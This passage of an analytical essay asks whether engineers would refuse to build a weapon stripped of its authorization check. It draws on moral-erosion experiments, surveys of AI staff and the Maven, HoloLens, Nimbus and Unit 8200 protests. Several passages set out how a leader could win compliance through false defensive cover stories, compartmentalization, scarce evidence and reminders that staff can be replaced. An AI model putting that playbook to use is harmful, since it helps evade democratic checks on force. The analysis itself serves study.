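When students decided in turn, about 95 percent took the money if someone ahead of them had, compared with about a third if nobody had. Only two of the 30 groups saved the donation. Students who decided first took the money 43.3 percent of the time in the first round and 76.7 percent in the second, after most of those who had held back learned that someone later in the line had made their sacrifice useless by taking the money. This is the reverse of Milgram's version with two refusing teachers, as acceptance can spread as quickly as refusal does. An employer who hires the most willing specialist first can tell everyone else that the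 work is already under way.

Students overestimated how likely their own choice was to change the outcome. In the charity groups whose members chose simultaneously, the true chance was about 0.2 percent, far below what they guessed, and they became more selfish as they learned more. Engineers who understand that an employer can replace them may therefore refuse less often than engineers who do not.

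### Does a moral norm defeat the excuse?

The fact that others will do something may be a weak excuse if everyone agrees it is wrong. Bartling and Özdemir tested this in a series of experiments in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), and the results were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's effect. An earlier version (2017) concluded more firmly that people did not use the excuse where a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but became more inclined to act selfishly where there was no such norm.

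Ziegler and colleagues found that people were more willing to do harm when others could do it in their place. Their participants traded for money, and each trade canceled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The researchers varied whether one person's abstaining would reduce the total number of trades. When each trader could supply the whole market, so that abstaining achieved nothing, 83 percent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The share was 16 percent when each person could trade one unit, and 32 percent when each could trade three but still could not replace everyone else.

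Participants still judged the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets. The researchers also gave some traders selected information from earlier sessions, which led them to expect more competitors to be active. Those traders then became more active themselves. This is good evidence that the belief causes the behavior, because the researchers changed the belief. It also means that a leader could get engineers to comply by convincing them that replacements exist, even if none do.

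The two findings may differ because one norm was clearer than the other, or because people in a market can see others break the norm. For a replacement weapon, the norm is probably unclear. Most engineers would recognize nerve gas as something decent people refuse to make, but far fewer have an opinion about whether a drone should require three approvals or one. A cover story about border defense would also make leaving out the extra approvals look like an ordinary design choice. A professional code that specifically covered the authorization check would make the norm clearer, though people can agree with a norm and still break it, as Ziegler's traders did.

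### Who takes the job, and who is left

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied what happens when people can choose their work. They first had 240 students in Zurich play a game in which lying could earn them money at the expense of another participant and a charity. They classed students who lied for gain as less concerned with morality. In groups of six, the students then competed for jobs over 15 rounds by naming the wage they wanted. In some groups the job was to give a client honest advice, while in others it was to recommend the one option out of ten that would cost both the client and a UNICEF malaria fund money.

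Nearly everyone wanted the honest job. The less scrupulous students asked for the dishonest job 91 percent of the time, and the more scrupulous students 62 percent. The honest wage settled near 2.9 Swiss francs, and the dishonest job paid about 2.6 francs more on average. Even at these higher wages, employers filled fewer than four of their six dishonest jobs on average. Over a fifth of the more scrupulous students never asked for the dishonest job, although they could have demanded up to 50 francs. Counting both types, about 17 percent of students would not do it at any wage on offer. If each of ten weapons specialists had the same chance of refusing, a project that needed eight would find enough of them about three times in four, so high pay would help the project's leader a good deal but would not guarantee a full team.

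Those students could reduce the harm by refusing, since some jobs stayed empty. In the second experiment, with 354 students, refusing could not reduce the harm because computer-controlled workers took any jobs the students left. The objectionable job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. A student who accepted the job could pay a small sum to move less money, much as George the chemist could slow the research by joining the laboratory.

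Someone who cared only about results should have wanted this job as much as one that moved donations the other way. The more scrupulous students still asked for it less often, 79 percent of the time compared with 97 percent among the others, and it paid about half a franc more than the opposite job. One student gave up the day's earnings and left the session, knowing that this would not change the donations. Some people therefore reject the replacement excuse even when it is true, as did the 17.9 percent who refused money for the mice without hope of saving them.

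Once such people have left a project, those who remain will be less likely to object to the next order. But the change in the first experiment was moderate. Less scrupulous students made up 27.5 percent of the sample and, at the employment rates Schneider and colleagues report, would have made up about 37 percent of those hired for the dishonest job. Most of those hired would still have been students who had not lied for gain. A leader who lets objectors resign can therefore expect a more compliant team that still contains possible whistleblowers.

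The project also loses the people most likely to limit the damage from inside. In the second experiment, the more scrupulous students paid to do good 40 percent of the time when hired for a job involving donations, compared with 16 percent for the others. But to the researchers' surprise, people hired for the objectionable job were more likely to pay to reduce the harm than people hired for the good job were to pay to increase the benefit. The researchers suggest that the higher wage made the payment easier to afford, or that some people were trying to ease their consciences. Neither explanation is certain, and nobody risked punishment for reducing the harm.

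Outside the laboratory, Schneider and colleagues compared Swiss wages with how immoral people considered each industry, including weapons manufacturing. Wages were 7 to 15 percent higher for each one-standard-deviation rise in perceived immorality, depending on the industries and raters, after allowing for differences such as workers' age and experience and the industry's size. Other features of these industries may explain part of the gap. Even if perceived immorality explains all of it, a government could easily pay a few dozen integration engineers 15 percent more.

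### From students to engineers

Engineers have more to lose by refusing than students who turn down €10. They may lose a salary and a security clearance, which is hard to regain without another employer to sponsor it. This should make them less willing to refuse. But a weapon that could kill hundreds of people also gives them a far stronger reason to refuse than the death of a mouse gives students. The experiments cannot show which difference matters more, so their percentages are poor predictions of how many engineers would refuse. Their comparisons between conditions are more useful, because there is no obvious reason why an example set by colleagues would influence students but not engineers.

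Having more time could also make engineers either more or less likely to refuse. Milgram's participants had less than an hour, with an experimenter pressing them to continue and nobody to consult. Engineers have months to talk to a spouse or a lawyer and to discover that a colleague shares their doubts. But they also have time to get used to the work, and repetition made people more selfish in several of the economic experiments. Weapons engineers have usually chosen the industry, so some of the people most likely to refuse will never have applied.

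No ethics committee would let researchers threaten participants' families, which means that none of these experiments tests coercion. Their participants could always walk out.

Research on employees partly supports what laboratory experiments suggest about colleagues and influence. Miceli, Near and others (2012), as reported in The Psychologist, suggested that organizations wanting staff to report wrongdoing should teach them what counts as sufficient evidence, discourage co-workers from dismissing their concerns, and make them feel that they have some leverage. A leader building a replacement weapon could do the reverse by keeping evidence scarce and reminding each engineer how easily they could be replaced.

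## Surveys: what engineers say they would do

In the staffing model, each engineer had a 30 percent chance of refusing, a figure chosen only for illustration. Between 2019 and 2021, three research teams asked people with the relevant skills what they thought of military AI, and two also asked what they would do if their employer took on such work. The results look contradictory, because nearly a third of researchers in one survey said they would resign or threaten to, while in another more people wanted to join a Pentagon project than to avoid it.

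### Machine-learning researchers and autonomous weapons

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

Only about two thirds of those people saw the question on weapons, because each was asked about two of three military uses, chosen at random. The question was whether they supported or opposed researchers in the country where they worked developing lethal autonomous weapons for that country's military, defined as weapons that can find and fire at targets by themselves after a person has switched them on. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed such work, compared with 20 percent for work on surveillance tools for intelligence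 agencies and 6 percent for work on military logistics.

Respondents who opposed the weapons work then selected the actions they would take if their own organization decided to do it. The options included doing nothing, avoiding the project, telling a superior, signing a petition, speaking out publicly and resigning. Among everyone who saw the weapons question, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly to the media or online. Among opponents, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to, 75 percent said they would actively avoid the project, and fewer than 1 percent said they would do nothing.

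The 31 percent may include people who would only threaten to resign, because the survey combined resigning and threatening to resign in one option. Avoidance matters more for staffing, because a project loses an engineer's work even if the engineer moves elsewhere in the company. The percentages imply that about 74 percent of everyone asked opposed the weapons work at least somewhat and that about 55 percent would avoid it, well above the 30 percent in the staffing model.

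Eighty percent of respondents worked in academia, and a third were doctoral students. Professors mostly choose their own research topics, so they risk little by saying they would avoid a weapons project. Academics and industry researchers gave broadly similar answers about which military work they opposed, but this does not show that people in industry would be equally ready to resign.

### AI staff and a soldier's headset

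*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of people in the AI industry by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. The title quotes respondents' reasons for and against working with the US Defense Department. CSET used LinkedIn to find people who listed AI skills and worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. It received 160 responses, a rate of 4 percent.

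Thirty-eight percent of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. The question did not specify the project's purpose, so Aiken and colleagues added an experiment. Each person read about one of five contracts their company was considering. One used machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States. Another used it to make soldiers more effective in battle through augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what the wearer sees. Two more were versions of these with American allies, and the fifth was for back-office work.

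Eighty-six percent were willing to work on the US disaster-relief project, compared with 42 percent for the US battlefield project. Each group had only 19 to 27 people, and the 42 percent was eight people out of 19, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 64 percent. The gap between the two kinds of project is more reliable, because it remained statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and allied versions.

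People also chose what they would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all five versions, 36 percent said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid it. Avoiding the project was the most common choice in the battlefield versions. Resigning or threatening to resign, joining a public protest and speaking out publicly were among the least common choices. An employer would barely notice most of this resistance unless the people avoiding the work were hard to replace.

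The survey also offers unusual evidence on whether staff know what they are working on. Only 17 percent said they always knew who funded their projects. Just over half said they worked, or had once worked, for an organization with Defense Department contracts, and more than half of those were referring to a past job. That leaves roughly a quarter who thought their current employer had such contracts, but federal contracting data showed that 63 percent worked at a company that had held one since 2015. Some of those contracts may have ended, and staff at a large company cannot follow everything it sells. But these were commercial companies, most of which had no reason to hide their customers from their engineers. A weapons program that compartmentalizes its work could keep its staff much less informed.

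Just over 40 percent said they would be more willing to take part in a project if its applications were defensive rather than offensive. A leader who falsely called the replacement weapon a border defense system could therefore recruit people who would turn down an openly offensive project.

### Software engineers and human supervision

The largest of the three surveys was *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND, a nonprofit research institute. Two Pentagon offices paid for the work. *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, the U.S. Department of Defense's application to run the survey, said that Google engineers had forced their company to abandon Project Maven, a contract to analyze video footage with AI. The department worried that such a divide could cut it off from the most advanced talent.

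Edwards (2022) reports in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* that RAND collected 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021. The respondents were engineers at large software companies, engineers at defense contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments. They read scenarios in which the US military used AI and rated how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios differed in how far the AI was from the battlefield, how destructive its action was, and how closely a human supervised it.

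CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, a later comparison of the two American surveys, reports that respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective and non-battlefield uses, including auditing financial transactions, optimizing battlefield supply chains, and using force to intercept unmanned weapons. Seventy-one percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision. Respondents also expressed significant concern about cases where the AI recommended killing someone and a human made the decision.

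The groups had more in common than the Pentagon had feared. More than three quarters of each group saw Russia and China as serious threats, and nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from foreign aggression. Respondents were more divided over lethal uses of AI, and about a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with them. Almost 20 percent of the contractors' engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent of those in Silicon Valley. A leader would probably look for integration engineers at the contractors first, because more people there have already accepted the idea of serving the military.

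### Why the surveys seem to disagree

| Survey | Who answered | Responses | A central result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers, mostly academics, in many countries | 524 (17%) | 31% would resign or threaten to over lethal autonomous weapons |
| Aiken and colleagues | AI staff at US companies | 160 (4%) | 42% would work on a headset for soldiers |
| RAND | US software engineers and computer science graduates | 1,178 (1.1%) | 71% were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force |

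The surveys disagree much less when they cover the same kind of weapon. Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons, and RAND's respondents also disliked unsupervised lethal force. Aiken and colleagues asked about a headset worn by a human soldier. Researchers can strongly oppose autonomous weapons and still accept a logistics contract without contradiction, and most researchers in Zhang's survey did not strongly object even to surveillance.

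The samples also differ. American researchers in Zhang's survey gave the US military an average trust score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public had given it 1.56. Aiken and colleagues found that people who had worked directly on projects funded by the Defense Department felt more positive about such projects than those who had not. The experience may have changed their minds, or people who disliked the military may have avoided the work. Either way, a survey of conference authors will overstate opposition among people who already build weapons.

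RAND measured comfort, whereas CSET measured willingness to work, and these can differ. An engineer who is uneasy about a weapon may build it anyway for the salary, and one who approves of it may still prefer to work on video games. Even stated willingness is only a prediction, and participants in laboratory experiments greatly overestimated how often they would refuse. Similarly, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Maven, but only a handful resigned.

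It is unclear which of these questions best matches the replacement weapon. If the weapon selects its own targets, the 58 and 71 percent figures apply. But if a drone fires when the leader presses a button, a human decides on each attack, so many engineers may see it as an ordinary supervised weapon. RAND varied how closely humans supervised the AI, which is different from how many people must approve an attack. Engineers might also object far more strongly to a weapon meant for use against their own parliament than to one meant for use against a foreign army, if they knew the intended target.

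### The people who did not answer

A large sample reduces errors due to chance, but it does not help if the people who ignore a questionnaire think differently from those who answer it. If nobody who ignored Zhang's email would resign or threaten to, the share among all 3,030 researchers would be about 5 percent instead of 31. If everyone who ignored it would, the share would be 88 percent. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the responses alone cannot rule out much in between.

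The problem is worse for the other two surveys, by RAND and CSET. RAND's response rate of 1.1 percent implies that it approached more than 100,000 people. James Ryseff of RAND had planned to recruit 500 employees each from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and those 1,500 would have exceeded the total number of responses RAND received. CSET's original report gives a response rate of 4 percent and 160 responses, but CSET later put the figures at 1.4 percent and 164.

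The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Committed pacifists might ignore an email about the Pentagon, or they might answer it to voice their objections. Aiken and colleagues tested this by removing references to defense and security from some invitations, and found no discernible difference in the response rate. This is mildly reassuring, though people who opened the questionnaire would soon have discovered its subject. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Respondents included more academics and had published less influential work. The researchers saw no sign of worrying bias, but they could not compare the two groups' opinions of weapons.

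### Opinion since 2021

All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which could have changed how engineers regard military work. Aiken and colleagues found that 40 percent of people who already felt positive about Pentagon projects said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to work on one, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. A war might therefore make supporters more willing without winning over many opponents, and an average across both groups would not show that they had moved further apart.

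More recent polling of national security professionals is a poor guide to whether engineers have changed their minds. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts about the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Mauro, in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, gives the number of participants as 111. As a group, they are closer to the people who would order or approve a weapon than to those who would write its software. The figures from 2019 to 2021 are therefore best treated as a record of opinion at that time.

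### Would enough people still be willing?

In the staffing model, a project that needs 50 of 2,000 software engineers can find them even if 90 percent refuse. All of the surveys found refusal rates well below that, so the differences between them hardly affect whether a project of this kind could be staffed.

The choice of survey matters much more when specialists are scarce. If a project must fill eight places from ten qualified people who decide independently, a 31 percent refusal rate gives it about a 36 percent chance of finding enough staff. At 55 percent, the share of Zhang's respondents who said they would avoid the work, the chance falls to about 3 percent. A leader could raise it to about 75 percent by widening the search to 20 specialists, even if each still had a 55 percent chance of refusing. If only half of those who said they would avoid the work actually did, the refusal rate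 would be about 28 percent, close to the figure in the original model.

These calculations probably overstate the specialists' power, because experienced weapons engineers may refuse far less often than conference authors. The engineers' refusal rate for a weapon that lacks an authorization check is unknown.

The answers about speaking out may be more encouraging than those about resigning. A quarter of Zhang's respondents said they would publicly criticize their organization's decision to research autonomous weapons. If only a tenth of them followed through, each engineer would have a 2.5 percent chance of speaking out. If 30 people know that the authorization check is missing and decide independently, the chance that at least one will reveal it is about 53 percent. If 2.5 percent of engineers resigned, that would be far too few to leave the project short of staff.

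## Company protests of 2018 to 2021: Project Maven and the military HoloLens

Unlike engineers answering a survey, employees at Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2019 had to decide how to respond to military work their employers had taken on. Google's employees got most of what they asked for, and Microsoft's did not. But Project Maven, the program Google left, is now one of the US military's most widely used AI systems, while Microsoft's military HoloLens headset was delayed for years and ended up with another company.

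### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to have AI pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the Pentagon paid a startup only $120,000 to train the model for the first demonstration.

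Google joined that September on an 18-month contract, and few of its employees knew. It worked through a go-between, ECS Federal, on terms that barred the Pentagon from naming Google without Google's approval. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) put Google's share at $15 million. A member of Google's defense sales team expected spending on the program to reach $250 million a year, and tied it to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud.

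Word of Project Maven spread inside Google in late February 2018, as Gizmodo (2018) reported, and the press published the news in March. Managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. They also said it was open source, which meant the military could keep using it whatever Google did.

In a letter, employees asked Google to cancel Maven and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology." They anticipated the excuse that other companies would do the work anyway, writing that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement made it no less risky for Google, given its motto, "Don't Be Evil," and its reach into billions of people's lives (Common Dreams, 2018). They also warned of damage to Google's "ability to compete for talent," according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning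 software*. By May, nearly 4,000 had signed and about a dozen were resigning. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter, The Intercept (2018) reported.

Maven needed far fewer workers than there were signers. When the general who helped lead it visited Google in October 2017, he met 50 members of the team. If the team was about that size, nearly all the signers did not work on Maven and could not have stopped it by withholding their labor, but they could make the contract embarrassing for Google to keep.

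Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a smaller group, nine engineers in Google's cloud division, had refused to build an "air gap," a security feature that keeps a customer's computers physically separate from other networks. Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature, but Google later built it and now sells it to governments.

On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would finish its Project Maven contract, which ran until March 2019, and not seek another. She said this was because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report cited by TOLOnews.

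A week later, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else built or used mainly to cause or "directly facilitate injury to people." It said it would continue other military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. It is unclear whether this wording would have excluded Maven, since Google had always said the software was meant to flag images. Employees also could not enforce the promise. Google withdrew it in 2025 and agreed to supply AI for classified military work a year later.

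### Maven without Google

Tadjdeh wrote in *Google Versus The Pentagon* that current and former Pentagon officials feared Google's withdrawal could have "disastrous effects." They had some reason to worry. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, saw Google as the best team in the world. Cukor wanted Google to supply both the algorithms and a kind of Google Earth for war, a digital map showing what the algorithms had found.

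According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and they stayed in use afterward, maintained by another company. Google helped with the handover. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), a Google executive told staff that the company taking over would run some of the work on Google's basic cloud service. In early 2020 Apple bought the company that maintained the algorithms and ended its work on Maven. The program continued after the acquisition, as it had after 4,000 signatures led Google to leave.

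Microsoft and Amazon "quietly took over" from Google, according to Data Center Dynamics, with work worth $30 million from 2019 and $20 million from 2020. The evidence is indirect. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* notes that these subcontracts did not mention Maven, though others under the same agreements with ECS Federal did. "Took over" is also slightly misleading, because Amazon was already handling some Maven computing in 2017, according to Google's leaked emails.

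For the map, Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyze the data, not just display it. Competing with other companies, it spent about six months developing a pilot that became the Maven Smart System. Palantir badly needed the business, and one person on the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life." It also had no qualms about war, and so resembled the keener chemist who would have taken George's place in Williams's example.

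The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps used it to help find Russian targets for Ukraine, and passed on 267 of them on the busiest day. Palantir's five-year contract began at $480 million in 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The new ceiling allows roughly $260 million a year, close to the figure in the 2017 Google email.

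In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of September. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. A Pentagon official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. NATO bought a version in 2025. Poland followed in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

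The protest may have slowed Maven. A member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for a mistaken American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, arguing that AI would otherwise have been checking the drone footage by then. But the team member had a stake in the program, and an Air Force inquiry attributed the strike to confirmation bias and poor communication, which better image recognition might not have fixed.

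Maven's first users, in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after improvements more than half its detections were wrong. It is plausible that the protests delayed the project by some months, mainly the map, but nobody can separate that delay from the delay these faults caused.

Exposure of Maven also led to more secrecy. Kraus writes that the government exempted it from journalists' freedom-of-information requests not long after the controversy, and that its budget is classified. Anyone who wanted to object to a later version of the system would have had less information.

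### Microsoft and the Army headset

In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt the company's augmented-reality headset, the HoloLens. The military version, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), closely resembled the battlefield headset in CSET's later survey of AI staff.

The Army announced the HoloLens contract, so Microsoft employees did not need a leak to learn of it. *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (Opinio Juris, 2019) quotes the contract's stated aims, which included "increased lethality." A month before the announcement, Microsoft had explained in a blog post why it would sell technology to the military.

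A group calling itself Microsoft Workers 4 Good published a letter on February 22, 2019. Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019) reports that the group wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing all weapons technology, and appoint an independent ethics board with the power to enforce that policy. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," the signers wrote, "and we demand a say in how our work is used." According to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*, the letter started with just over 50 signatures and later had more than 250. The press reported no group resignations like those at Google.

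Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, refused within days. He said the company had been open about its decision, and that what mattered was not the wishes of 100 people but "being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy," according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns (Update)* (2019). Nadella had a contract to protect when he made this democratic objection to refusal.

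In March 2021 the Army moved to production, with an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years for about 120,000 headsets. The letter had made no visible difference, but soldiers' experience with the headset later changed the program. The Army put off issuing it to combat units, and in April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army might spend the whole sum on a system soldiers would not want to use. In a field test that year, soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and some complained that light from the display could give away their position. Congress then refused most of the money the Army wanted for more headsets in 2023 and paid for a redesign.

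In February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril, a weapons company, announced that Anduril would take over the program, and the Army approved the transfer that spring. Microsoft stayed on as a cloud supplier. Six years after the letter, Microsoft had largely given up the work its employees objected to, though not because they had asked it to. The Army still wanted a headset, and in September 2025 it hired Anduril and a smaller company, Rivet, to build competing prototypes of a successor.

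There is no evidence that reluctant staff caused any of the technical trouble by working badly, though in principle they could have. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2022 that about 100 people had left Microsoft's HoloLens team in a year, many of them for Meta, which was hiring for its own headsets. That is around eight times the number who resigned from Google over Maven, but there is no sign that conscience was a major reason for the Microsoft departures.

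### The JEDI cloud contract

Google and Microsoft also made opposite choices about the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google left the bidding in October 2018, while Microsoft stayed in. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The missing certifications would have been reason enough to leave, so Google may have given up little chance of winning. But the nine engineers had contributed to the certification problem if the missing air gap was part of it.

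Microsoft employees published a letter that same month urging their company not to bid on JEDI. Aiken and colleagues recount that Microsoft bid anyway and won in October 2019. Amazon then sued over the award, and the Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021. Staff objections had no part in the cancellation. *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) describes the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI. Google received a share of it about four years after leaving the bidding for JEDI.

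### Why Google gave way and Microsoft did not

| | Google and Maven | Microsoft and the headset |
|---|---|---|
| Signers, out of all employees | About 4,000 of 85,000 (5%) | Over 250 of 130,000 (0.2%) |
| First contract, against one year's revenue | $15 million, $111 billion (0.01%) | $479 million, $126 billion (0.4%) |
| How staff learned of it | Internal rumor, then the press, about five months after signing | Public announcement |
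| Stated purpose | Flagging drone images for human review | Training and fighting, with "increased lethality" |

About one in 20 employees signed in protest at Google, compared with one in 500 at Microsoft. That probably explains much of the difference in how managers responded, but not why so many more people signed at Google.

Microsoft's contract was openly about making soldiers deadlier, while Google could say that its software only sorted pictures, so a more visible military purpose was not the reason. Concealment may have mattered more. Employees who discover a secret contract have a grievance against their managers as well as the Pentagon, and some of those who resigned from Google told Gizmodo that executives had become less open with staff. Microsoft had already made its case in public, and in the same blog post it offered to let employees who objected to a project move to other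 work. Manson says many companies later did the same. The arrangement costs a large employer little, and it moves likely objectors away from the work they might otherwise expose.

Money could also explain the outcomes. Maven brought in a tiny sum, while the headset contract was about 30 times larger and gave Microsoft a major customer for a product that had sold poorly to the public. But each contract was worth less than half a percent of the company's annual revenue, and Google also risked losing much larger military sales.

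The scarcity of each project's own staff does not explain why Google let its contract lapse while Microsoft kept its own. Far fewer people can design a working military headset than can train software to recognize a truck, so the staffing model gives Microsoft's engineers more power than Google's. That power was never tested, because the Microsoft signers asked management to cancel the contract and did not organize the headset's designers to stop work. Google's concern was a wider shortage of AI researchers. Every large technology company was competing for them in 2018, and the academics who signed against Maven included people who taught Google's future recruits.

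The two protests took place less than a year apart, in much the same labor market, so the labor market can't explain why they ended differently. It may explain why later protests had less success. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026) that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize.

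Rivals were ready to replace Google. The sales email described the bidding for Maven as a race among "AI heavyweights." This may have made it easier for Google to leave, since executives who expect the work to continue without them can satisfy their employees without feeling that they have abandoned the military. Any ranking of these explanations is a guess, because there are only two cases and they differ in many ways, including what Nadella and Google's leaders each believed a company owes its government.

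### What the employees vetoed

Google's employees ended their company's part in Maven, but stopping Maven itself would have required every capable supplier to refuse. The formula for a blocking group applies to companies as well as people. If five companies could do the work and the Pentagon needed one, all five had to decline. Cukor lost his first choice in 2019 and a company maintaining the algorithms in 2020, but he could still turn to other suppliers.

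Even the employees' veto over Google's part in Project Maven was slow to take effect. Thirteen months passed between the first rumors inside the company and the end of the contract, and Google spent the last nine working on a project it had already decided to leave. Maven's software spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. With a similar delay, a leader who wanted a replacement weapon before a parliamentary vote could have used it before losing the supplier.

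The protesters were also in an unusually favorable position. They learned what the project was for, could find other jobs, and worked for a company that cared what potential recruits thought of it. A leader could avoid most of this opposition by having a firm like Palantir or Anduril build the replacement weapon from the start, because people who join such firms already know they will be working for the military. Those employees may not know that the authorization check is missing, though, and neither protest shows how they would react if they found out.

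## Company protests of 2024 to 2026: cloud contracts and military use of AI models

Maven and the military HoloLens were single products with a known military purpose. By 2024 the same companies were selling armed forces general cloud computing, and soon afterward general-purpose AI models, which a customer can use in ways the supplier never sees. Employees kept protesting, but Google had begun firing protesters. In 2026 Anthropic, a supplier, itself refused the Pentagon's terms, which tested how quickly a government can replace a whole company.

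### Google and Project Nimbus

Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. On April 16, 2024, members of the employee group No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more than 20 others the following week. The company said everyone it fired had helped disrupt its offices, while the organizers said some had only been bystanders.

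Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics." Google also said that Nimbus was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work. The contract continued, and in October 2025 the Guardian reported that it forbids Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even for uses that break their ordinary terms of service. If that is correct, the protesters were asking Google to use a power it had given up three years before the sit-ins.

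In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership." Staff who opposed a weapons contract could no longer argue that it broke a published company rule.

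### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of phone calls by Palestinians. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. A Microsoft employee group, No Azure for Apartheid, had been protesting the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year. In May, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

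After the report, protesters camped on Microsoft's campus and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired at least four employees over the protests. But on September 25 Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because Microsoft does not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Its other work for the Israeli military continued.

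The protesters got part of what they wanted, though the journalists probably deserve more of the credit. Microsoft had done little in response to more than a year of protest, but it acted seven weeks after the journalists' report. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments to customers. The protests may still have made the report harder to ignore.

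The cut-off also came late. According to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the August report, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Several companies can store recordings on that scale, so Microsoft was easy to replace.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic should have been much harder to replace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model," Anthropic's Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

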